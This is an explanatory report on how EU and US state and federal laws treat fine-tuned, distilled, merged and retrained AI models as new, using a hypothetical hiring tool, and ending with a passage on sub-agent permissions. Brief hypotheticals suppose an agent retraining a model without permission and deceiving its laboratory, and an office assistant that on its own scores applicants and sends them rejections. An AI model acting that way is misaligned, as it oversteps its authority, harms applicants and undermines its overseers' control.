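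A laboratory can change a model's behaviour considerably over several years while the model remains the same in law. This is a problem for people who need to tell versions apart. For example, an applicant assessed in March cannot tell from the model's legal identity which version was used to assess her, because the model had the same legal identity in September.

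## How US frontier-model laws count derived models

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's, and its laws on powerful models have no one-third rule. A few states regulate *frontier models*, the most powerful general-purpose models, to reduce *catastrophic risk*. They define this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These laws clearly cover the US laboratory that trained P. To see whether they also cover the hiring company, suppose it uses its tool to recruit in California and New York too.

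### The 10^26 line

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A *foundation model* is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A developer that trains a foundation model with 8×10^25 FLOP and later adds 3×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model, although neither run exceeds the threshold alone.

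New York's RAISE Act (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*) now has almost the same wording, as does a law Illinois enacted in July 2026. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Suppose P's laboratory had published P's weights and the hiring company had fine-tuned them with 3×10^20 FLOP. The result is arguably a frontier model, because the count includes P's original training. But the company isn't a frontier developer, because it used only a tiny fraction of that amount itself. The laboratory did not make or release the new version, so on this reading nobody has a duty to report on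 it.

Illinois lawmakers considered an explicit rule on this point. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, the original trainer would not have been the developer of a version made by an unaffiliated person. The modifier would have been its developer only by meeting the definition in its own right. The text that later passed the Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, omits both provisions. The outcome is probably the same without them, because a developer still has to use the compute itself, but a court would have to infer it.

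None of the three states' laws mentions merging, so a merge of two fine-tunes raises the same double-counting problem as Q3 does under the EU guidelines. The statutes refer to "the original training run" in the singular, which suggests counting a shared base once.

### When a change requires a new report

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

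The statute does not define "substantially modified". It requires the larger developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a change is big enough to require a new report. Each developer therefore sets its own test, and two developers could make the same change but disagree about whether it requires a new report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they use.

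New York's amended law has the same reporting rule. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also requires large developers to file a statement identifying the company and its owners, and to renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. Because the statement registers the developer, a modified model does not need a separate entry.

### New York's abandoned distillation clause

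New York's legislature originally covered distilled models explicitly. The bill it passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a model as a frontier model if someone made it by distilling another frontier model and spent more than $5 million on compute. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Only the final training run counted towards the $5 million, so the cost of generating the larger model's output did not count.

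The governor signed the bill in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 replaced the whole article. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the distillation clause. In New York, as in California, a distilled model will count only if its own training passes 10^26 FLOP.

The lost clause would have covered fewer companies than it seems to, because the duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up that distilled P for $6 million would have made a frontier model but would have had no duties. The clause would mainly have stopped the largest laboratories from treating their own small models as exempt.

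### SB 1047's rules for fine-tunes

The California Legislature had written fuller rules for derived models in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). A "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. At $3 an hour for an H100 running at half speed, 3×10^25 FLOP costs about $50 million, so the compute threshold would usually have been harder to meet than the cost threshold.

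The bill also defined "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies and copies combined with other software. It would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Supporters could argue that only the original developer can make a model hard to misuse before others obtain it. But a company that publishes weights cannot supervise what others do with them, so the duty might have discouraged publication.

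Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his reasons was that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but much lighter duties and no separate rule for derivatives.

### Federal bills

Congress has several proposals for a frontier-model law but has not passed one. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Like the state laws, it sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning toward it. But it defines a "substantial modification" differently, as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a new risk assessment, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights.

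Under this definition, releasing P's weights could be a substantial modification even though the weights don't change. That is sensible, because strangers could then remove P's safeguards. But retraining P to behave differently behind the same interface might not count. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write detailed criteria, which could close this gap.

Other proposals rely less on compute. According to LegiSletter's *H.R. 8094*, the bill would cover a model with any of the following: potentially dangerous capabilities, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A popular or dangerous student model could therefore count even if its training used little compute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department designate the covered models.

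A federal law could also displace the states' definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would override state laws on model development for three years.

| | California, New York, Illinois | New York's first version | SB 1047 (vetoed) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the developer? | whoever uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train the model | whoever has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on such models | whoever trains a covered model, or fine-tunes one above the line | whoever uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train the model |
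| Does a fine-tune count? | its compute adds to the total | no separate rule | yes, from 3×10^25 FLOP and $10 million | its compute adds to the total |
| Does a distilled model count? | only if its own training passes 10^26 | yes, above $5 million | only if its own training passes 10^26 and $100 million | only if its own training passes 10^26 |
| Does a merge count? | no rule | no rule | probably as a derivative | no rule |
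| What happens on modification? | new report if the change is substantial | yearly review of the safety protocol | original developer's duty of care covers derivatives | new report if the change in deployment needs a risk assessment |

### S, and a P that an agent retrains

S falls outside all of these laws and bills, except that the Commerce Department could in theory designate it. Its training took 2×10^21 FLOP, 1/50,000 of the threshold. P's training doesn't count towards S, because the company never trained P and S contains none of P's weights. S is probably not a foundation model either, since it learned only to summarise CVs. S would also have fallen outside New York's first version, because the company spent about $3,300, against a threshold of $5 million, and S lacks P's general abilities. Q1 and Q3 are also outside the state laws, because Q's training took only 6×10^24 FLOP.

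Suppose instead that P's laboratory lets an agent retrain P every night on the previous day's conversations. The agent cannot be a frontier developer, because New York's definition of a person lists individuals, companies and other organisations. The laboratory remains the developer, and each night's version of P is a frontier model because its total training compute already exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

A new report is due only when the laboratory releases a substantially modified version. Small changes can add up, as with nightly fine-tunes of Q. If each version gives different answers from the previous one on 0.1% of test questions, P could differ from the last reported version on up to 10% of them after 100 nights. Under SB 53, the laboratory chooses whether to compare P with that version or with the previous night's.

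If the laboratory uses the retrained P only internally, it does not have to produce a transparency report, because that duty applies to models that others can use. A large developer must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The laws differ more if the agent retrains P without permission. In California, unauthorised changes to a model's weights must be reported only if they lead to death or injury. The laboratory might still have to report if the agent deceived it in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours even if nobody was harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, points out that three of the bill's four types of incident require no harm.

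### Does compute track capability?

The main argument for a compute threshold is that larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. According to its preamble, SB 53 also aims to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. As in the EU, a compute threshold meets the first two criteria well but the third less well.

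Distillation is a problem for this argument because a student can acquire much of a teacher's ability with little compute. In DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a 2024 US mathematics contest, and a student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6%. The gap was wider in competitive programming, where R1 had a rating of 2,029 and the student 1,691. If the student's 800,000 training examples averaged 5,000 tokens, three passes over them took about 2.3×10^21 FLOP, roughly as much as S. The student started from a Qwen model that already had considerable skill, but its total compute was far below 10^26 FLOP even with Qwen's training included, and R1's total probably was too.

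A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's US developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In *Written Testimony* to the Select Committee in April, Mahmood had put Chinese models about seven months behind and also attributed some of their success to extraction.

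The Zhipu example is weaker evidence against the threshold than it appears, because the comparison does not establish how much compute Zhipu used or how much of the model's skill came from distillation. The model may not have been distilled with little compute. The comparison does suggest that rules for the first developer to reach a dangerous capability may give the public only a few months' notice before others catch up.

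Lawmakers anticipated part of the objection in SB 53's findings, where they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but cannot make the changes itself. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis from September 2025, lawmakers had removed a regulator's power to adjust the definition and replaced it with the annual report.

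The FRONTIER Act is less flexible because the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The department would have to review the threshold every two years and consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms. Those advances let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to keep the law focused on a few leading companies, but the department would also need the power to lower it to cover every model that poses a catastrophic risk, which the bill also gives as a criterion. A capability test like the one in H.R. 8094 would address student models trained with little compute more directly, but a developer could not be sure of the result until it had trained the model.

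### American products built on Chinese models

The House chairmen's report relies on a model's ancestry instead of compute. It warns that after a company downloads an AI model, others can adapt it, rename it and build it into products without disclosing its origin. It treats those products as carrying the original model's training and behaviour.

Its main examples are American, including Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The committees accept that running the models in the US greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, but they count the models as Chinese despite Airbnb's customisation and control of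 the product.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking by the companies in the parts of the House report it reviewed. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the report recommends barring Chinese AI models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. By contrast, lightly fine-tuning Qwen would not make Airbnb a frontier developer under SB 53.

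Ancestry is a reasonable basis for suspicion, because fine-tuning often leaves a parent's hidden faults in place. But a ban based on ancestry needs a limit. If Q came from a Chinese laboratory, Q1 would count as Chinese after $500 of fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether it would still count after $50 million. The number of models such a ban would affect is also unclear. DoorDash told the committees it had deployed 25 Chinese model "families", each with costs of at least $5,000, and one family can contain many fine-tunes.

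Measures against distillation by foreign laboratories address a different kind of derivation. The House report accuses Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest answers from American models. PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models* describes a bill, H.R. 8283, that would punish foreign entities for this kind of extraction. In both cases the alleged wrong is how the developers obtained the answers, so it would not arise if the original model's developer had permitted the distillation.

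The hiring company could still attract suspicion because it is foreign to the US and its agent collected many of P's answers to train S. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* describes distillation campaigns as sending a model tens of thousands of queries to mimic it, and P's laboratory might see a similar pattern in its logs. In its defence, the company could say that it used its own account and, if true, that its contract allowed the training.

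An origin rule also has to account for models of mixed descent. The R1-Distill models based on Llama have American weights but were trained on a Chinese model's answers, so a rule based only on weights would count them as American. It would also count a Qwen model as Chinese even if Alibaba had trained it on an American model's answers.

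## When EU law counts several components as one system, or a changed system as a new one

Q3 and S took far too little compute to reach any threshold in EU or US law. But the hiring tool sorts job applicants, and the AI Act's rules for AI systems cover that use regardless of compute. To apply those rules, the company first has to know whether Q3 and S are one system or two. If the tool changes after launch, the company also has to know whether it is still the system that its provider checked.

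### A definition without a boundary

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. This definition separates AI from ordinary software. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience probably falls outside it, because the spreadsheet follows a fixed rule instead of inferring how to sort them.

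The definition does not help determine where one AI system ends and the next begins. Q3, S, the screening tool that contains both, and the agent that built the tool all fit it. An inspector could therefore count one, two or more AI systems without misreading the Act.

### Intended purpose

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law already requires an outside body to check the product. Or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas. One is employment, where the listed uses include recruiting and selecting people.

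The classification depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. It does not depend on the weights. A copy of Q3 that ranked customer complaints by urgency would be a different system from the Q3 that ranks applicants, and only the one that ranks applicants would be high-risk.

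Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can avoid the high-risk class by describing its product narrowly only if all its materials are consistent with that description. A provider that presents a general-purpose system as useful for everything is treated as intending its high-risk uses too, especially where these are feasible and foreseeable. A clause in the terms of service that rules out hiring does not help if the sales material promotes the product to recruiters. Adding a human reviewer does not lower the class either, because the reviewer does not change the system's purpose.

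Article 6(3) allows a provider to exempt a system with a use listed in Annex III if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, polishes finished human work, spots patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself but must document its reasons and register the system in the EU database. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting how well they will perform at work, can never be exempt.

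### Components that influence a decision together

The exemption gives vendors a reason to divide their products into small parts. Suppose a vendor splits a CV ranker into four modules. The first converts CVs into a table, the second removes duplicates, the third marks the entries that match the job advert, and the fourth sorts applicants by their number of matches. The vendor argues that the first three do only procedural or preparatory work and that the fourth is an ordinary sort without AI, but recruiters still receive a ranked list of applicants.

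The European Commission covers combined systems in the Annex III part of its draft, not in the general principles. If several AI systems form part of a larger one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as a single system for risk classification. A module then loses any exemption it could have claimed alone. The rule also covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

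A procedural or preparatory function still keeps its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence an individual case. The law firm Freshfields reads this as a limited exception. For example, the company's spam filter might discard an application by mistake, but it can still count as separable because the company uses it for all its mail and would keep it without the hiring tool. The module that converts CVs into a table is not separable, because the ranking depends on it.

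The draft is less clear about agents. A later paragraph denies the exemption to any AI system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this would deny the exemption even to a sub-agent that only translates the company's canteen menu. The paragraph refers back to the main rule, so the Commission probably meant the condition to apply here too, but the final text should include it.

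The rule determines only the risk class. If a company combines components from three vendors, they may form one high-risk system, but the rule does not determine which of the four companies is its provider. Horion, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, still calls the rule "a particularly helpful signal" as agentic systems spread.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow. The guidelines appear not to have been adopted by early December. Like the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, the final version would not be binding.

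### Substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For a hiring tool, the provider does this itself.

A later change is a *substantial modification* under Article 3(23) if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, and under the Act's preamble it counts as a new AI system.

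Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after launch do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation.

The same change can therefore produce a new system for one provider and not for another. Suppose two vendors retrain identical hiring tools every month. The first vendor's assessment covers monthly retraining and allows a gap of up to three percentage points between the invitation rates for men and women. The second's does not mention retraining. If a month's retraining moves the gap from one point to two, the first vendor still has the system it assessed, but the second may have a new one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls the scope of the initial assessment a strategic choice because it determines who has to reassess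 what later.

The idea comes from EU product law. The *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's general guide to product rules, has three conditions for treating a modified product as new, which Schnurr sets out:

- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee;
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen;
- someone makes the product available again or puts it into service.

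A factory that fits a much stronger motor to a metal press would probably meet all three conditions. The manufacturer of a modified product does not have to repeat tests on parts the change did not affect. Software updates count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

The AI Act's wording is broader than the Blue Guide's because a change only has to "affect" compliance. On a literal reading, an unplanned update that made a hiring tool more accurate for older applicants could create a new system, because it would affect the tool's compliance with the accuracy requirement. The Blue Guide's condition about risk would avoid that result. The Act's preamble links its concept of substantial modification to the established one in product law, which is a good reason to read the Act and the Blue Guide together.

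This test and a compute threshold can give opposite results. Of the three invented fine-tunes of Q, the short run on harsh hiring decisions would very probably be a substantial modification of a hiring tool. The long run on familiar text probably would not be, although it used 1,000 times as much compute.

A system can also become new without any change to its model. Schnurr lists new system prompts, access to outside tools, and different safety filters or human oversight among the changes that may matter. If the company stopped having recruiters check the tool's rejections, the system might no longer meet the oversight requirement, even though its software would be the same.

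### Five changes to one hiring tool

Schnurr gives an example similar to the hiring case. A retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then also uses the system to assess employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges applicants' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial conformity assessment did not anticipate it. The system now has a second purpose on the high-risk list, new kinds of data and a new function.

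He then describes four smaller changes and leaves open whether they are substantial. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the Act's wording.

| Change | Do the model's weights change? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises | no | probably, unless the vendor assessed it for those jobs |
| The HR department regularly retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications | yes | probably not, if the vendor planned for this and the results stay within the assessed limits |
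| The HR department changes how much each criterion counts and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's settings | no | probably not, within the range the vendor assessed |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly | yes | probably, unless the vendor planned and assessed the replacement |

The first change is the hardest to judge. The retailer still uses the tool to recruit outsiders, and Schnurr finds it unclear when an expansion within one listed use becomes substantial. But intended purpose includes the specific context of use, and a competency profile for shelf-stackers is little help in choosing accountants.

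The third change can do damage even though the vendor supplied the settings, for example if a user doubles the importance of unbroken employment. The vendor should therefore test such settings at both ends of their range, because otherwise the first assessment will not cover everything users can do.

For the fourth change, documentation that says only "we may upgrade the model" should not be enough, because the vendor cannot foresee how an unnamed future model will treat applicants. A useful plan would list the tests that a replacement must pass. Under the weights test, the retrained tool and the tool with a new model would be new systems. But on this reading of the Act, the tool with a new model and the tool that the retailer uses for every job are more likely to be the new systems.

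### Routine updates and gradual drift

Schnurr argues that routine updates should normally stay outside these rules. Developers update AI systems constantly, and if each update could trigger a new assessment, they would have a reason to delay improvements. Applicants would then be exposed to faults that the vendor already knew how to fix. The provider must also monitor the system after launch, whether or not an update is substantial.

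Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are members of CERRE and supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. Large technology companies would benefit from a lenient rule, which is a reason to check the argument carefully. The argument is sound, though, because a rule that discourages repairs can harm the people it is meant to protect.

Gradual drift is the difficulty here, as it is with nightly fine-tunes of Q. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 42% of qualified applicants without a career break and 40% of those with one, and each quarterly update widens the gap by one percentage point. After two years the gap is ten points, although no update looked important when the vendor compared it with the previous version.

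As a backstop for this problem, Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of small updates has together become substantial. He adds that regulators should weigh the value of these reviews against the extra work for providers. That work can be small if the provider keeps the test cases from the first assessment and runs each year's version on them. Each review has to compare the current version with the system that the provider originally assessed. In the example, the first yearly review would find that the gap had tripled, from two points to six.

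Two versions of a system can also be in use at once, because providers often test an update by sending some users to the new version and the rest to the old one. Schnurr notes that this could count either as research on a future product, which the Act exempts, or as deployment of a modified system. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and high-risk systems have a separate procedure for those, with a test plan, registration and informed consent. Unless the provider has followed that procedure, it is better to treat the test as deployment, because an applicant rejected by the test version still loses the chance of a job.

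### An update that alters three other systems

Comparing a system with its own past does not reveal every change in its behaviour. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that connects four high-risk systems from different vendors. System A scores each patient's risk before an operation. System B suggests anaesthetic doses, which are more cautious for patients whom A scores as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward and sets its alarm limits according to A's score. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

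A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the other three systems now receive different inputs, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

For example, suppose C uses its tightest alarm limits for patients with a score of 10% or more. The old version of A gave an 80-year-old woman a score of 12%, and the new version gives her 8%, which is closer to her real risk. C now uses looser limits for her and waits longer before it alerts a nurse. C's vendor had tested those limits only on patients whom the old A scored below 10%, which would have excluded her.

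If the law treated the four systems as one, the update would change the whole system, and the hospital would need an assessment of the whole. The Commission's rule on joint influence does not clearly make them one system. It belongs to the guidance on Annex III, whereas clinical software mostly falls under the rules for regulated products. It also determines only the risk class, and the individual systems are already high-risk.

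The hospital connected the systems, so it could be the provider of the combination. That seems harsh, because the hospital bought four products that had each passed an assessment and may not have the expertise to test them together. A lighter solution would be for A's vendor to tell its customers about each recalibration, and for C's vendor to state which version of A it used in testing. The Act already goes some way towards this by requiring providers to monitor, where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems after launch.

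### How someone else becomes the provider

Under Article 25, an importer, distributor, deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

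The retailer that adapted its recruitment tool for promotions would probably become a provider by the second route. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, rewrote the article's rules on what happens when a system gets a new provider. The original vendor would no longer be the provider of "that specific AI system", meaning the retailer's altered version, but would remain the provider of the tool it sells to everyone else, so the law would treat the two versions as separate systems when assigning duties.

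The original vendor must help the new provider. The help listed in the amended article is technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is poorly drafted because it sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original vendor from its role as provider. Read literally, a vendor that forbade high-risk uses could remain the provider of a high-risk version that someone else made. The legislators probably meant to remove only the duty to help.

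The original provider may never learn about the new system. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider about the changes, and a company that sells access to a general-purpose system can hardly monitor what every customer builds.

He uses a general-purpose chat system to show how far the third route might reach. A company that builds a tool on it to rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not changed the model. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider if it gives the chat system to all its staff, and HR staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates before ranking them by hand. If that were enough, many employers would become providers without realising it.

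The third route fits worst when an agent takes up a high-risk use without anyone asking. For example, an employer's general assistant, told to clear the HR inbox, might score the job applications it finds there and send rejections to the weakest applicants, even though nobody chose to use it for hiring. Schnurr concludes that the route is not well suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

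The Commission's draft classification rules could settle part of this. If the seller marketed the assistant for every kind of office work, its intended purpose probably included hiring, which would make the seller the provider of a high-risk system from the start. If the seller clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the employer is the better candidate for provider once it knows about the scores and keeps using them, because it has then adopted hiring as a purpose. Article 25 does not satisfactorily determine who was the provider when rejections were sent before anyone noticed the scores.

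### Dates and missing guidance

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The duties for general-purpose models continue to apply, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

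Much of the official guidance was also still to come. In May 2026 the European Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and in June Schnurr listed substantial modification among the topics the AI Office was developing guidance on.

Systems already in service when the rules begin to apply have a grace period until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarified in the Omnibus that the grace period covers a whole "type and model" of system. If a vendor put one unit on the market in time, it can keep selling units of the same design. "Model" here means a product model, as in a model of car, so two copies that run on the same weights could belong to different models.

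The Act's preamble treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Whether a change to an older system is substantial therefore determines whether the high-risk duties apply to it at all. If the hiring company put Q3 and S into service in 2026 and never changed them significantly, it could run them after December 2027 without meeting those duties. This gives the company a reason to leave known faults unfixed, the same problem Schnurr raises about routine updates.

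### Q3 and S as one high-risk system

Q3 is high-risk by itself because it ranks job applicants, which is a listed use. Under the Commission's draft, ranking is more than a narrow procedural task. Q3 also profiles applicants by evaluating their personal information to predict who will suit the job, so no exemption is available.

S has a better argument for separate treatment, since it only shortens CVs. Whether that argument succeeds depends on where the summaries go:

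| Use of the summaries | Result under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Q3 ranks applicants from them | one system, because S feeds the ranking |
| Recruiters read them beside Q3's ranking when they decide whom to invite | probably one system, because both outputs influence the decision |
| Staff file them after the decision and nobody uses them to judge applicants | probably two systems, and S is not high-risk |

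The second arrangement is the most natural reading of the hiring case. A summary that leaves out the reason for a career break can keep an applicant from getting an interview even if Q3 ranked her fairly. Q3 and S are therefore best treated as one high-risk system, although they have different weights and training and may share no ancestor. None of the five tests of sameness groups systems by their joint effect on a decision. The test of a common responsible person does put Q3 and S together, but it would also include every other AI the company runs.

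The company is the provider of this system because it had the system developed and put it into service, which includes using it for the first time internally. The definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, also requires the company to put the system into service under its own name or trademark, and the company could object that an internal tool has neither. But applicants encounter the tool through the company's own recruitment process, and if the objection succeeded, companies could avoid the high-risk rules by building their tools in-house.

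The company can become the provider without Article 25, because the agent built a new system for it from models and did not alter a finished one. The case is also easier than that of the assistant in the HR inbox, because the company asked the agent to speed up the screening of applications and so chose the high-risk purpose, even though it did not choose the models. The agent's seller may separately be a provider of the agent, if it marketed the agent for hiring or for every kind of work.

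As provider, the company could plan for some later changes in its assessment. The assessment might allow the agent to fine-tune Q each month on recent applications and repeat the merge, provided that the new Q3 passes a fixed set of tests. It should not let the agent replace Q2 with a different fine-tune it downloads, because the company cannot foresee what a stranger has put into it.

Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies part of it to agree in writing on what information and help the provider will receive. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of parts this covers. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so the company appears to need an agreement with Q's publisher, even though the publisher does not know the company exists.

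P's laboratory probably does not need such an agreement for S, because P supplied the training answers but is not part of the running system. Q2 is the hardest case, because its weights are in Q3 and its maker is a stranger who may not reply. Unless the stranger agrees to supply the information, the safest course is to rebuild Q3 without Q2.

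## Sub-agents: part of the parent agent or separate agents

The agent that built Q3 and S used 20 sub-agents. Anyone who wants to limit what sub-agents may do, test them in advance or trace a mistake to one of them has to decide whether they are 20 separate agents or parts of one.

### How an agent starts a sub-agent

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes how an agent in Claude Code starts a sub-agent. The agent makes a tool call, as it would to search the web. Its model writes a description of the task, and the harness, the software loop around the model, opens a new conversation with that description as the first message. The rest of the sub-agent's set-up comes partly from the parent and partly from a developer's file defining that kind of sub-agent.

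| | What a new sub-agent gets by default |
|---|---|
| Model | the parent's, unless the parent or the developer chooses another |
| Instructions | its own standing instructions, the task description and usually the project's instruction files |
| Conversation history | none |
| Memory | none of the parent's, but a developer can give it a folder of notes that lasts between conversations |
| Tools | most of the parent's, but not the one for putting questions to the user |
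| Permissions | the parent's |
| Lifetime | until it finishes or reaches a limit on its steps |
| What it returns | a final report, without the work behind it |

A sub-agent starts without the parent's conversation, so it can miss something the user said. If a recruiter told the hiring orchestrator not to mark candidates down for career breaks, the sub-agents would learn of this only if the orchestrator repeated it or someone had put it in the project's instruction files.

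Credentials and approvals tie a sub-agent more closely to its parent. The sub-agent can use the parent's open connection to an outside service, such as a database, and the service may not be able to tell which of them sent a request. When a background sub-agent needs approval for an action, Claude Code passes the request to the user. If the user approves that kind of action for the rest of the session, the approval covers the parent too. But no agent can give approval on the user's behalf.

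In Claude Code, sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. Up to twenty can run at once, with no limit on the total over a session. The parent can usually resume a finished sub-agent with its full history, because Claude Code keeps the transcript for 30 days by default.

OpenAI's programming agent Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a sub-agent inherits its parent's access limits, including any changes the user made during the session, although a developer can define a kind of sub-agent that may only read files. In June 2026, Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked for them. By September, OpenAI had a setting called Ultra that lets ChatGPT delegate without being asked, so a user may not know how many agents worked on a request.

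### Helpers, copies and agents that others run

Most sub-agents are temporary helpers that do one task and report back. A *fork* in Claude Code starts with the parent's entire conversation, tools and instructions, but it is still temporary if it returns one result and stops.

A user can also copy a whole session into a new background session. This copy is lasting because it can take on new tasks that never appear in the original. The two are nearly identical at first, but after a week of separate work they may have different histories and tasks. It makes sense to count a copy as a separate agent once it takes its tasks from someone other than its parent.

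Delegating to an agent that another organisation already runs is different again. The parent can send it a message and read the reply, but usually cannot see its instructions or its logs, and cannot shut it down. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, sort deployments into three tiers according to the rules that bind every agent involved:

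- Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs all the agents.
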